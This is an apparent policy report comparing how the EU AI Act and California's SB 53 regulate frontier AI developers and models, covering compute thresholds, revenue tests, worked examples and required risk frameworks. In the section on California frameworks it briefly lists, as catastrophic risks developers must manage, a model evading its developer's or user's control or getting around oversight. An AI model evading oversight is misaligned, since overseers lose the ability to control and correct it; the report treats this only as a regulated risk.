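# How the EU AI Act and California's SB 53 combine duties on AI developers with duties on individual models, and what they leave uncovered

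## Two laws that regulate both the developer and the model

The EU AI Act and California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) set rules for the most capable AI models and the companies that build them. Most of the EU's Act, adopted in 2024, covers AI systems in particular uses, from machinery to border control, and one chapter covers general-purpose models. SB 53, signed in September 2025, deals almost entirely with frontier models. Broadly, both laws require a developer to assess the gravest risks from its models, explain how it manages them, and report serious incidents to a public authority. Some of these duties apply to the company's conduct as a whole, while others apply to each new model.

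### General-purpose models and training compute

A general-purpose AI model, such as the large language models behind OpenAI's and Google's chatbots, can competently perform a wide range of different tasks, and other software can build on it. SB 53 uses the term "foundation model" for much the same thing, meaning a model trained on broad data, designed for general output and adaptable to many tasks. After a developer trains such a model, the developer and many other companies turn it into products such as chatbots, coding agents and search tools. A dangerous ability in the model can appear in any of these products, which is the main reason to regulate the model as well as the products. Article 55 of the EU AI Act deals with "systemic risk", a risk that is specific to the most capable models and can spread at scale along this chain of companies.

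Many general-purpose models are too weak to cause much concern, so both laws use training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, to pick out the strongest. The European Commission, the EU's executive, treats a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 operations and it can generate language, or images or video from text. That threshold is low, and The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not* reported in July 2025 that the research group Epoch AI had already identified at least 201 models of that size. Above 10^25 operations, the Act presumes systemic risk, as the law firm briefing Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner's *Racing towards the August 2025 EU AI Act compliance deadline* (2025) explains, and the heavier duties begin. SB 53 has a single threshold of 10^26 operations, ten times higher, and counts later fine-tuning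 towards it.

One reason to count operations, even though the worry is about what a model can do, is that the two have tended to go together. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection argues in *SB 53* (2025), an analysis written for legislators, that progress in AI has come mostly from "scaling", or putting more resources into training. On that view, the most advanced models at any time are generally the ones that took the most computation to train.

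The other reason for using compute is practical. When California's Department of Technology recommends changes to SB 53's definitions, the law requires it to consider whether a developer can know before training or release that the law will cover it, how complicated the determination is, and whether outsiders can verify it. Compute meets the first criterion very well because a developer has to plan and pay for a training run and so knows roughly how large it will be, whereas nobody can test a model's abilities until the model exists. Compute does less well on outside verification because anyone without access to the developer's records has to estimate how much was used.

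Lawmakers knew the weaknesses of the compute threshold when they adopted it. The committee's analysis notes that as training becomes more efficient, a catastrophically harmful model may need less compute. It also quotes the expert group that advised California's governor, which rejected any single threshold because different AI systems pose different risks. Both laws therefore allow for adjustment. The EU can classify a model as posing systemic risk on other grounds, such as benchmark results or having at least 10,000 registered business users. California's Department of Technology must send the Legislature recommendations every year, the first by 1 January 2027, but only the Legislature can change the definitions.

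### Duties on the firm and duties on the model

A firm-level duty applies to a developer's conduct as a whole, regardless of which model it is working on. One example is Commitment 8 of the EU's voluntary Code of Practice, which covers who inside a company is responsible for managing systemic risk. According to the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), a provider that signs the code must allocate four responsibilities: overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring its management, and providing assurance. The provider must also give the people responsible enough staff, money, information and computing power.

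A model-level duty applies separately to each covered model. Under SB 53, for example, a developer must publish a transparency report by the time it releases a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an old one. The report must include the release date, supported languages, intended uses and a few other facts. A company that releases five frontier models in a year must publish five of these reports, while maintaining a single allocation of responsibilities.

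Duties on developers and duties on individual models address different problems. Testing a model can show that it gives useful help with a biological weapon, but not whether anyone at the company has the authority to delay its release, or whether a thief could copy its weights (the numerical parameters that make it work) from the company's servers. A company may also have excellent written procedures and still misjudge one model.

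### Where the two laws came from

The Commission proposed the EU law in 2021 to regulate AI systems according to whether their risk was unacceptable, high or limited. Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, later added the chapter on general-purpose models, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing on the Act's timetable. The chapter uses the vocabulary of product regulation. Its duties fall on a "provider", which develops a model or has it developed and places it on the market under its own name, much as a manufacturer does with a machine.

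The chapter leaves many details unspecified. For instance, Article 55 requires providers of systemic-risk models to evaluate them with protocols "reflecting the state of the art" but does not define those protocols. The Code of Practice of July 2025 supplies the detail, with chapters on transparency and copyright for all providers of general-purpose models and one on safety and security for those with the most advanced models. Signing is voluntary, but a provider that does not sign must show the Commission another adequate way of complying. On 18 July 2025, shortly after the Code appeared, the Commission adopted guidelines on whom the duties cover. DLA Piper's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) describes them as part of the same package.

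SB 53 was California's second attempt, after State Senator Scott Wiener's earlier and far more demanding bill, SB 1047. That bill covered models that took 10^26 operations to train and cost more than $100 million. Before training began, a developer would have needed safety protocols and the ability to shut the model down completely. The bill also required outside audits and banned the release of any model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024, arguing that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public false confidence, because smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous.

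Newsom then convened a working group led by the academics and policy experts Fei-Fei Li, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar and Jennifer Tour Chayes. Its final report, of 17 June 2025, endorsed no particular bill but recommended an approach it called "trust, but verify". *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment study of how California is applying the approach, explains that because companies hold most of the expertise, the state lets them design their own risk management, makes them disclose the evidence behind it, and gives public bodies the means to check. Three weeks after the working group's report, Senator Scott Wiener expanded SB 53 along these lines, as announced in *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*. Until then the bill had dealt with whistleblowers and a public computing cluster.

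The Legislature narrowed the bill considerably before passing it. According to the committee, amendments removed independent audits that would have started in 2030, lowered the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, and raised the revenue threshold for a "large" developer from $100 million to $500 million. Newsom signed the amended bill on 29 September 2025. Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* compares the bill with SB 1047 and lists SB 1047's shutdown and pre-training requirements among the provisions that SB 53 omits.

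SB 53 kept SB 1047's 10^26 compute threshold, which is odd given the governor's veto message, but the duties he accepted for developers above it are much lighter. The financial test also changed, from the cost of training the model to the revenue of the company and its affiliates, so the heaviest duties now depend on the firm as well as the model.

### When the duties began, and what changed in 2026

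The EU phased its rules in. European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* gives three dates:

- On 2 August 2025 the duties began for models new to the market.
- On 2 August 2026 the Commission gained the power to enforce them, including with fines.
- By 2 August 2027 providers must bring models that were on the market before August 2025 into line.

For the first year, providers had legal duties, but there was no one to enforce them. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, sent its first formal requests for information soon afterward, on 24 August 2026.

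SB 53 contains no start date for its duties on developers, so it followed California's default rule that a statute passed in an ordinary session takes effect on the following 1 January. The duties and the Attorney General's power to sue over them both began on 1 January 2026.

In July 2026 the EU amended its AI Act through a package known as the Digital Omnibus. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July, postpones the rules for high-risk AI *systems* to December 2027 and August 2028. It does not change Articles 51 to 55, which classify general-purpose models and set their providers' duties. Steptoe's *EU AI Act amendments enter into force* (2026) also concludes that the amendments neither suspend nor defer the duties on models.

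The Omnibus made one change that indirectly affects those duties, removing the Commission's power to approve a code of practice by a formal legal act. The Commission now assesses whether a code is adequate and publishes its assessment. According to the regulation's preamble, codes have limited legal effect and give no presumption of conformity. Signing the Code therefore gives a company a recognised way to show compliance, but does not oblige the Commission to presume that the company complies.

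Later guidance explains existing obligations without adding new ones. For example, the Commission's October 2026 publication on Commitment 8 sets out priorities and a checklist for a commitment already in the Code.

### The main duties side by side

The table covers the main duties in both laws. Duties marked "Code" come from the safety chapter of the EU's Code of Practice and bind only its signatories. SB 53 defines a large frontier developer as a frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

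| Law | Duty | On whom it falls | Firm or model | Trigger | Who receives the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Act | Technical documentation and a summary of training data | Providers of general-purpose models | Model | Placing the model on the EU market | AI Office on request; companies building on the model; the public, for the summary |
| EU Act | Policy for complying with copyright law | Providers of general-purpose models | Firm | Placing a general-purpose model on the EU market | No regular recipient |
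| EU Act | Notification | Providers of systemic-risk models | Model | The model meets the compute threshold, or the provider learns that it will | AI Office |
| EU Act | Evaluation, risk mitigation and cybersecurity | Providers of systemic-risk models | Model | The model's classification as posing systemic risk | No regular recipient under the Act itself |
| EU Act | Serious incident report | Providers of systemic-risk models | Model | A serious incident | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
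| EU Code | Safety and Security Framework | Signatories with systemic-risk models | Firm | Having a systemic-risk model to notify | AI Office |
| EU Code | Model Report | Signatories with systemic-risk models | Model | Placing a systemic-risk model on the EU market | AI Office |
| SB 53 | Frontier AI framework | Large frontier developers | Firm | Becoming a large frontier developer | The public |
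| SB 53 | Transparency report | All frontier developers; large ones must add risk assessments | Model | Releasing a new or substantially modified frontier model | The public |
| SB 53 | Summary of risk assessments on internal use | Large frontier developers | Firm | Every three months, or another reasonable schedule the developer sets | Office of Emergency Services, in confidence |
| SB 53 | Critical safety incident report | All frontier developers | Model | Discovering an incident | Office of Emergency Services; another suitable authority if lives are at imminent risk |
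| SB 53 | Ban on false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk | All frontier developers | Firm | Making a statement | No recipient |
| SB 53 | Protection for whistleblowers | All frontier developers; large ones must add an anonymous channel | Firm | Being a frontier developer | Attorney General, federal authorities or people inside the company |

The labels "firm" and "model" are slightly imprecise for some duties. California's internal-use summary counts as firm-level here because it is due on a schedule and can cover several models at once, though it is about what those models might do.

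Nearly all the duties in the EU Act's own text apply to individual models. The most important firm-level document, the Safety and Security Framework, comes from a code that providers may decline to sign, whereas SB 53 requires developers by statute to publish a framework and follow it. The EU Act does, however, directly require providers to evaluate their models and reduce the risks they find. SB 53 mostly requires developers to describe and disclose what they do, and then requires the large ones to do what they have described.

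### Why even the firm-level duties start from a model

Each of the firm-level duties applies to a company because of a model it provides or trains. In the EU, a company is subject to the chapter if it provides a general-purpose model, and to the chapter's heavier duties if the Act classifies one of its models as posing systemic risk. The California statute, reproduced in AGORA's archive of AI laws as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a frontier developer as a person who has trained, or begun to train, a frontier model. Revenue matters only in deciding which frontier developers count as large frontier developers.

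Suppose a company has $20 billion in annual revenue and its largest model took 9 × 10^25 operations to train. If that model is on the EU market, it is well above the EU's threshold, and the company has all the duties for systemic-risk models. SB 53 places no duties on the company, so it doesn't need a framework or a transparency report and doesn't have to report incidents. It becomes a large frontier developer under SB 53 when it starts a training run that it intends to take to 2 × 10^26 operations. It must then have a framework covering its security, governance and internal use of frontier models, even though its managers, servers and security team may be the same as the day before.

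A duty on the developer can also cover only some of its models. California requires a developer's framework to cover its frontier models, so the developer can leave out smaller ones. The whistleblower rules, which are in a different part of California's code, are broader because they define catastrophic risk by reference to any foundation model. An employee responsible for safety at a frontier developer can therefore report a dangerous model trained with fewer than 10^26 operations, even though the framework need not mention that model.

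There is a decent argument for starting from a model. A company needs to know whether the law applies to it, and "has trained a model above this size" is a much clearer test than "is a company whose conduct could be dangerous". The size test also spares smaller developers, which was one of the California Legislature's stated aims. The drawback is that a developer's conduct is regulated only if it has trained a large enough model. SB 53 places no duties on a company just under the threshold, even if its security is careless. The Legislature acknowledged at least part of this problem, finding that models from smaller companies, or from behind the frontier, may come to pose significant catastrophic risk and that further legislation may then be needed.

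Neither law requires a developer to get a license to develop AI or approval to release a model. In California, a developer can publish its transparency report when it releases the model. In the EU, a provider must notify the AI Office of a systemic-risk model but does not have to wait for clearance. The EU chose not to require clearance for general-purpose models, since its Act does require some high-risk AI systems to pass an assessment by an outside body before they go on the market. The Omnibus made the AI Office responsible for some of those assessments.

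Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), adopted on 20 July 2026, the Commission can order urgent interim measures, such as keeping a model off the market, before it opens formal proceedings. To do so, it needs a risk of serious damage, for example to health or safety, and evidence that on its face points to a breach of the Act. The Commission therefore has to learn of the danger in time and act on it, since a provider that hears nothing from the Commission is free to release its model.

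## Deciding which firms and models are covered

The EU AI Act classifies each general-purpose model by whether it poses systemic risk. SB 53 classifies the developer, first by whether it is a frontier developer and then by whether its revenue makes it a large one. The EU test leaves more room for judgement than California's, which uses only training compute and revenue. A provider can argue that a model above the EU's compute threshold does not pose systemic risk, and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold as one that does.

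### The EU test

Article 51 of the EU AI Act puts a model in the systemic-risk class if it has "high-impact capabilities" or if the Commission designates it. The law firm Steptoe explains that high-impact capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model has them if its training took more than 10^25 operations.

A provider can contest the presumption when it notifies the European Commission of the model. According to the Commission's *Article 52*, an online edition of the text as it stood after the July 2026 amendments, the provider may submit arguments that the model "exceptionally" poses no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics. If the Commission finds the arguments insufficiently substantiated, it must reject them and the model stays in the class, so the burden of proof is on the provider. A provider probably has the best chance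 with a model that used a lot of computation but turned out mediocre, for example because its developer used outdated methods.

The Commission can designate a model that the presumption does not cover. It can do so on its own initiative or after a "qualified alert" from the Act's scientific panel, a group of independent experts. It applies the criteria in Annex XIII, which include training compute, the number of parameters, the size and quality of the training data, benchmark results, the number of users, and the model's autonomy and access to tools. A provider must wait at least six months after designation to request a reassessment, and must give detailed reasons that have arisen since the decision.

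The Commission has to notice a model before it can designate it. The duty to notify applies to any model with high-impact capabilities, so a provider whose small model matches the best on the market should notify the Commission too. But a model trained with less than 10^25 operations is not presumed to have those capabilities, so the provider has to compare its own model with everyone else's and conclude that it deserves heavier regulation. Few companies will be eager to do that. The scientific panel's alerts partly address this problem, as does the Commission's duty to publish an up-to-date list of systemic-risk models, which outsiders can check for missing ones.

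The Commission can also change the threshold. Article 51 requires it to do so by delegated act, a kind of secondary legislation, when developments such as better algorithms or more efficient hardware make that necessary. Article 52 also lets it amend the criteria in Annex XIII by delegated act.

The EU AI Act applies to any provider that makes a model available in the EU, wherever the provider is based. The model might be offered as a download, for instance, or through an API (a connection that lets other software use the model). Providers of open-source models are exempt from some of the ordinary duties if they publish the weights, charge nothing and let anyone modify and redistribute the model. This exemption does not cover systemic-risk models, and SB 53 has no exemption for open-source models.

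### The California test

SB 53's definition of a frontier developer, as AGORA reproduces it, includes anyone who "has trained" a frontier model, with no end date. A company that retires its only frontier model and then trains only smaller ones therefore still appears to be a frontier developer, although it may have no frontier model left for most of the duties to apply to.

The revenue test for large frontier developers counts the previous year's gross revenue from all lines of business. It includes the revenue of any company that controls the developer, is controlled by it, or has the same owner. A small laboratory inside a large corporate group is therefore a large frontier developer if it trains a frontier model. An independent start-up that trains one does not become a large frontier developer until the year after its revenue passes $500 million, even if it has raised billions of dollars.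 If it passes that figure during 2027, it becomes a large frontier developer in January 2028.

Neither test has an exception. A developer cannot avoid coverage by arguing that its 10^26-operation model is harmless, and no California official can designate a dangerous model below the threshold. According to the California Assembly committee's analysis, an earlier version of the bill covered foundation models below the compute threshold and let the Attorney General adjust by regulation which developers it covered. Legislators removed both provisions in response to opposition and replaced the Attorney General's power with an annual report by the Department of Technology.

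### What counts as training compute

A developer can estimate the size of a run by multiplying the number of chips, the operations each can perform per second, the share of that speed it expects to achieve, and the length of the run in seconds. For instance, 20,000 chips that can each perform 10^15 operations a second, working at 40% of that speed for ten million seconds (about 116 days), perform 8 × 10^25 operations in total. According to Steptoe, the Commission says in its guidelines that it expects providers to make this estimate before a large run begins, and to notify it then if the result is above the threshold.

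Deciding which computation to include is harder. Developers first "pretrain" a model, usually by having it predict enormous amounts of text. They then train it further, often with reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the developer's software strengthens whatever led to successful attempts. SB 53 expressly includes computation used for reinforcement learning, fine-tuning and other material modifications. Recital 111, in the EU Act's preamble, includes computation used for activities "intended to enhance the capabilities of the model prior to deployment", such as pretraining, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning. Reinforcement learning is not among these examples but clearly fits the description.

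The two laws differ most on synthetic data, meaning training material that another AI model has produced. The EU counts the computation used to generate it, while SB 53 does not mention synthetic data. Suppose a developer uses 3 × 10^25 operations to generate text with an existing model and 9 × 10^25 to train a new model on that text. Under the EU's approach, the total is 1.2 × 10^26. In California, the developer could argue that generating the text was not part of the "original training run", which would leave the new model below the threshold. A regulator could reply that the text had no other purpose, and the definition does not settle the question.

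SB 53 is also unclear about models built on another developer's work. Suppose a company downloads a model that someone else trained with 9 × 10^25 operations and adds 2 × 10^25 of its own. The statute counts the original run together with later modifications, so the result, at 1.1 × 10^26, appears to be a frontier model. But a frontier developer is a person who "has used, or intends to use" enough computing power to pass the threshold, and this company has used only 2 × 10^25. On that reading, the model has no frontier developer, and nobody has to publish a transparency report for it. The company could also be read as a frontier developer, because the definition of the developer refers back to the definition of the model, which includes the original run.

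The Commission's guidelines cover this case more directly. A company that modifies someone else's model becomes the provider of a new model if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. According to Steptoe, the guidelines' indicative test is whether the modification used more than a third of the original training compute. A third of 9 × 10^25 is 3 × 10^25, so the company in the example would not become a provider, and the original developer would keep its duties for the original model. If the company had added 4 × 10^25 instead, it would be presumed to be the provider of a new systemic-risk model.

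Neither law counts the computation a model uses when it answers a question. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, warned that laws on frontier AI largely assume that more capable models come from bigger pretraining runs, while the major companies were turning to other methods, such as having a model reason at length before it answers. Both laws partly meet this objection because they count training after pretraining. The objection still holds for reasoning at the time of use, since a developer can let a finished model reason for ten times as long without adding to its training total.

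A smaller difference between the laws is which operations they count. The EU counts only floating-point operations, while California also counts integer operations. Neither law adjusts for numerical precision, so an operation on 8-bit numbers counts as much as one on more precise 16-bit numbers, which takes a chip longer.

### A worked example

Larch and Sorrel are two invented companies that sell in the EU and have no affiliates. Larch had revenue of $900 million last year and has three models. It pretrained model A with 8 × 10^25 operations, used another 4 × 10^25 on later training, and released it. Model B, also released, took 4 × 10^25 operations in total but is as capable as A, because Larch had improved its methods since training A. Model C took 2 × 10^26 operations, and only Larch's own staff use it. Sorrel had revenue of $300 million last year and has released one model, D, which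 took 1.5 × 10^26 operations.

| Model | Developer and its revenue | Training compute | Above the EU's threshold? | Frontier model under SB 53? | SB 53 transparency report? | Must an SB 53 framework cover it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Larch, $900 million | 1.2 × 10^26 | Yes | Yes | Yes, with risk assessments | Yes |
| B | Larch, $900 million | 4 × 10^25 | Yes | No | No | No |
| C | Larch, $900 million | 2 × 10^26 | Yes | Yes | Not unless Larch releases it | Yes |
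| D | Sorrel, $300 million | 1.5 × 10^26 | Yes | Yes | Yes, basic facts only | No, as Sorrel needs no framework |

Model A is a frontier model only because California counts later training. It had used 8 × 10^25 operations by the end of pretraining and crossed the threshold halfway through the later stage. If Larch planned that stage from the outset, it became a frontier developer on the first day of pretraining, since the definition includes computing power that a developer "intends to use". If Larch decided on the extra training only after seeing the pretrained model, the duties began later. Compute appeals to regulators because it gives advance warning. That warning is therefore weaker for reinforcement learning, which a developer can extend whenever the results look promising.

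Model B shows the most serious gap. Suppose Larch's tests find that A can give expert-level help with a biological weapon. B is just as capable, so it presumably can too. SB 53 requires Larch to publish a summary of its assessment of A and to follow its framework in handling A. It requires neither for B, even though Larch is a large frontier developer with a framework already in place and a safety team that could apply it to B. If Larch withdrew A and sold only B, customers would be using a model with the same dangerous ability, and Larch would not have to report on it. Larch may still include B in its framework voluntarily.

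In the EU, Model B is at four times the threshold and in the same class as Model A. Larch could try to rebut the presumption, but it would have little chance because B performs as well as a model that took three times the computation. Model C is also above the EU threshold, but whether the EU duties apply to a model that never leaves the company is discussed under internal use.

Sorrel used more computation for its model, D, than Larch used for A, but has lighter duties in California. It has only the duties SB 53 places on all frontier developers, so it doesn't need a framework, and its transparency report can leave out any assessment of catastrophic risk. The EU has no revenue test for systemic-risk models, so it treats D the same as A.

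The revenue test spares smaller companies the cost of a full risk-management programme. That is reasonable for companies that are actually small, but less obviously so for Sorrel. Training D on the 20,000 chips described above would take about 217 days, or 104 million chip-hours. At an assumed rental price of $2 per chip-hour, that single run would cost more than $200 million, and a company that can spend that much can probably afford to write a framework. If a corporation with $1 billion in revenue bought control of Sorrel, the affiliate rule would make Sorrel a large frontier developer without any change in D.

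### Capable models below California's threshold

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, has disclosed that it has models roughly like Model B. Its chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), wrote on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier of capabilities, took less than 10^26 operations to train. Kaplan added that many took considerably less and that outsiders had typically overestimated the amounts.

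*backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, reports that Anthropic clarified on Twitter that the figure includes reinforcement learning and other training after pretraining. The clarification came from the account of Sam McCandlish, the company's chief architect. The figure therefore matches SB 53's definition on this point. If it had covered only pretraining, some of the models could have been over SB 53's threshold after all, as model A is. It is less clear whether the figure includes the generation of synthetic data, but SB 53 is unclear about that too.

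Anthropic did not name the models. Because it said only "most," some released models may exceed 10^26 operations, and the statement does not cover unreleased ones. A single training run above 10^26, whether or not the model is released, makes a company a frontier developer, so the disclosure does not imply that Anthropic is outside SB 53. It does mean that most of the Claude models released in the law's first year did not need a transparency report, provided that Anthropic counts compute as the statute does. The EU's lower threshold would still cover a model trained with, say, half or a fifth of 10^26 operations.

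Kaplan expects the gap to widen. According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese news report on the disclosure, he thinks a developer may eventually be able to stay at the frontier without any single training run above 10^26 operations. He thinks compute will still matter because developers need vast amounts of it for experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning. But neither law counts the experiments, and SB 53 does not address synthetic data, so a growing part of a developer's computation may never be included in the total that California uses.

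Anthropic has a stake in the argument. According to the same report, the company has been calling since June 2026 for a threshold of 10^25 operations for large developers, and the disclosure supports that position. That gives outside evaluators a reason to check the figures but hardly justifies assuming they are wrong, since a company that wanted to avoid regulation would have done better not to disclose them.

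### How efficiency gains wear down a fixed threshold

A developer with better methods can reach the same level of capability with less computation. To measure how quickly this happens, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined results from many benchmarks into a single scale, on which they could compare models that had never taken the same tests. They estimated that efficiency improves about sixfold a year. If a level of capability takes 10^26 operations today, then after *t* years it takes

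10^26 ÷ 6^*t*

operations. After one year that is about 1.7 × 10^25, which is well below California's threshold but still above the EU's. After two years it is 2.8 × 10^24, and the model falls below both. It crosses the EU's threshold after roughly 15 months. At the same rate, the threefold difference between models A and B amounts to about seven months of progress, so a developer could plausibly release both within a year.

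These calculations assume that the sixfold rate holds at every size of training run, which probably overstates the gains for small runs. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, explains that many improvements help large runs far more than small ones. In Davidson's example, which uses made-up numbers, "mixture of experts", a design in which only part of a model is active at a time, might make a run of 10^20 operations 1.1 times as efficient and a run of 10^25 operations four times as efficient. A developer trying to reproduce today's best model with a thirty-sixth of the computation would therefore gain less from some new methods than the average rate suggests. The computation needed would still fall, but it might take three years instead of two to fall that far.

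Developers are also spending more on training, which pushes more models over any fixed threshold. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts that between 103 and 306 models will exceed the EU's 10^25 threshold by the end of 2028. The research group Epoch AI concludes that regulators who use compute thresholds must either handle many models or raise the threshold over time. If Kaplan is right that outsiders have been overestimating training runs, forecasts based on public estimates may be too high. But even a third of the paper's upper figure, about 100 models, would be a lot for one office to supervise.

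Whether to raise or lower the threshold depends on its purpose. A regulator who wants to watch the most advanced models should raise it as training runs grow, or the list will fill up with models that are no longer remarkable. But if the concern is a particular ability, such as expert-level help with a biological weapon, the regulator should lower the threshold, because that ability gets cheaper to produce every year and remains just as dangerous when many models have it. The two laws mix these aims. The EU defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models, while SB 53 defines a frontier model by the amount of computing used to train it and catastrophic risk by deaths and damage.

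### Why lawmakers still use compute

*Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) makes the best case for keeping compute as a measure. It argues that regulators should use compute to pick out models that deserve a closer look, through notification, evaluations and risk assessments. The results should then inform which safeguards a model needs. On this view, a compute threshold is a first filter that does not have to measure danger accurately, but regulators should update it and combine it with other measures as the technology and the market change.

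Compute is also practical as a first filter because a developer can know it in advance, so Larch could have had its framework ready before it started training C. If the law had instead covered models that pass a certain biology test, Larch might have disputed the choice of test. Larch and Sorrel also add up operations in the same way, whatever their models are for, so a compute threshold applies to both companies in the same way.

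But a compute threshold can be a poor guide to what a model can do. Some of the evidence comes from capability scores that Anthropic published with its disclosure, which 机器之心 reports. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text before any later training. Yet on Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks, GPT-4o scored 127 and o1 scored 142.5. GPT-4.5 had a better pretraining loss than either but scored 137, below o1. The comparison uses loss rather than compute, so it does not directly test either law's threshold. It does show how much capability a developer can add after pretraining, which supports counting later training, as both laws do.

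Outsiders also have trouble checking the number. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) associates leading frontier models with roughly 10^27 operations. Two days after it appeared, Anthropic disclosed that most of its models for the year had used less than a tenth of that. Both statements could be true, since other models may be much larger. But an outsider relying on the article's figure would have assumed that SB 53 clearly covered Anthropic's new models, and could not have found out otherwise until the company chose to publish.

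A filter that will sometimes be wrong should err toward including too much, and there should be a way to correct its mistakes. The EU's design comes closer to this. Its threshold is low, a provider can try to have a model removed if it doesn't belong, and the Commission can add a model that the threshold missed. California set a higher threshold and left out both corrections, so the state doesn't have to judge individual models, but it also has no way to deal with model B.

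A low threshold burdens companies whose models pose little risk. In November 2026, David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, made this objection to a proposed federal threshold of 10^25, arguing that well-funded laboratories can absorb compliance costs more easily than small ones. The objection is strong where the duties are expensive, but lawmakers can address much of it with a revenue test like California's, which reserves the most expensive duties for large companies.

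### California's review of its definitions

The California Department of Technology's first recommendations on SB 53's definitions are due by 1 January 2027, less than a month after Anthropic's disclosure. The department must consider three terms: "frontier model", which is meant to cover models at the frontier of development; "frontier developer", which is meant to cover companies that are themselves at the frontier; and "large frontier developer", which is meant to cover those with ample resources.

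The Department has to consider whether determinations can be made early, simply and verifiably, as well as similar thresholds in international standards and federal law. If Congress or a federal agency adopts a definition, the Department must align its recommendation with that definition as far as SB 53's purposes allow. New York's RAISE Act also uses 10^26 operations, so if California alone changed its threshold, the same model could count as a frontier model in one state but not the other.

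The California Department of Technology must also take account of input from academics, companies, the open-source community and government bodies. It invited comments through an online form and said it would review only those received before 1 June 2026, six months before Anthropic published its figures. The Department can still consider those figures, because the statute separately requires it to assess "recent evidence and developments". But people who commented in the spring did not know that most of the year's Claude models would be under the threshold. As of August 2026, the state's register of agency reports showed no report on the definitions (California Department of Technology, *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*).

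The review's terms make some of the threshold's problems easier to fix than others. If Larch's models are among the best in the world, B is at the frontier just as A is, and the Department could recommend a definition that includes it. A definition based on capabilities would do this most directly, but developers would find it harder to tell early on whether they are covered. A lower compute threshold would stay simple and cover more companies. This report discusses the choice between these definitions later, with the other proposals for closing the gaps.

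The review is less suited to dangerous abilities that come to require much less compute. By 2028 a small company may be able to reproduce A's abilities with a few times 10^24 operations. Its model would be far behind the frontier, and under the statute the Department is supposed to keep the definition of a frontier model at the frontier. Covering that company would probably take a different kind of law, as the Legislature anticipated in its findings.

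Even if the Department recommends a change at once, an ordinary bill passed in 2027 would not take effect until 1 January 2028, 27 months after Newsom signed SB 53. If the computation needed for a given level of capability fell sixfold each year, it would fall about 56-fold in that time, from 10^26 operations to 1.8 × 10^24.

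## Writing the company-wide risk framework

A company with covered models must write down how it will manage the most serious risks from them. SB 53 calls this document a frontier AI framework, and the EU's Code of Practice calls it a Safety and Security Framework. AI companies were writing these documents before either law required them. The evaluation group METR proposed the idea in 2023, and Anthropic adopted the first one that September. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* counts twelve developers that have published one.

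### The ten matters in a California framework

Under California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, a large frontier developer must write a framework, publish it prominently on its website, put it into practice and comply with it. The framework must describe how the developer approaches ten matters:

1. building national and international standards, and industry best practice, into the framework
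2. setting thresholds for capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk, and assessing models against them
3. reducing the risks that those assessments reveal
4. reviewing the assessments and safeguards when deciding whether to release a model or use it extensively inside the company
5. using third parties to assess the risks and the safeguards
6. updating the framework, and deciding when a changed model counts as substantially modified
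7. protecting unreleased model weights from theft and tampering
8. identifying critical safety incidents and responding to them
9. governing the company so that staff actually carry out these processes
10. managing catastrophic risk from internal use, including from a model that gets around oversight

SB 53 defines catastrophic risk narrowly. According to Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* (2025), it means a foreseeable and material risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve a model doing one of three things: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; acting without meaningful human oversight to carry out a cyberattack, or to do something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person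 did it; or evading the control of its developer or user. If a gang used a model to attack a power grid but supervised every step, the attack would arguably fall outside this definition, so a developer could leave that risk out of its framework.

The statute requires a developer to describe how it "approaches" each matter, but leaves the standard to the developer. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee (2025) told legislators that the bill prescribes no particular standards for these disclosures. On the fifth matter, outside assessment, OpenAI writes in its *Frontier Governance Framework* that it "may solicit and obtain input from external experts". That sentence probably satisfies the statute because it describes an approach, even though OpenAI could comply with it without consulting anyone.

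Developers have a legal duty to comply with these documents, unlike the voluntary policies that came before. A company that ignored its own policy used to risk mainly embarrassment, but now California's Attorney General can sue it. SB 53 also prohibits large developers from making materially false or misleading statements about their compliance, except for reasonable statements made in good faith. Unfortunately, the duty to comply makes precise promises riskier than vague ones. A developer that promises 20 days of testing breaks the law if it stops after 15, while one that promises "appropriate" testing faces much less legal risk.

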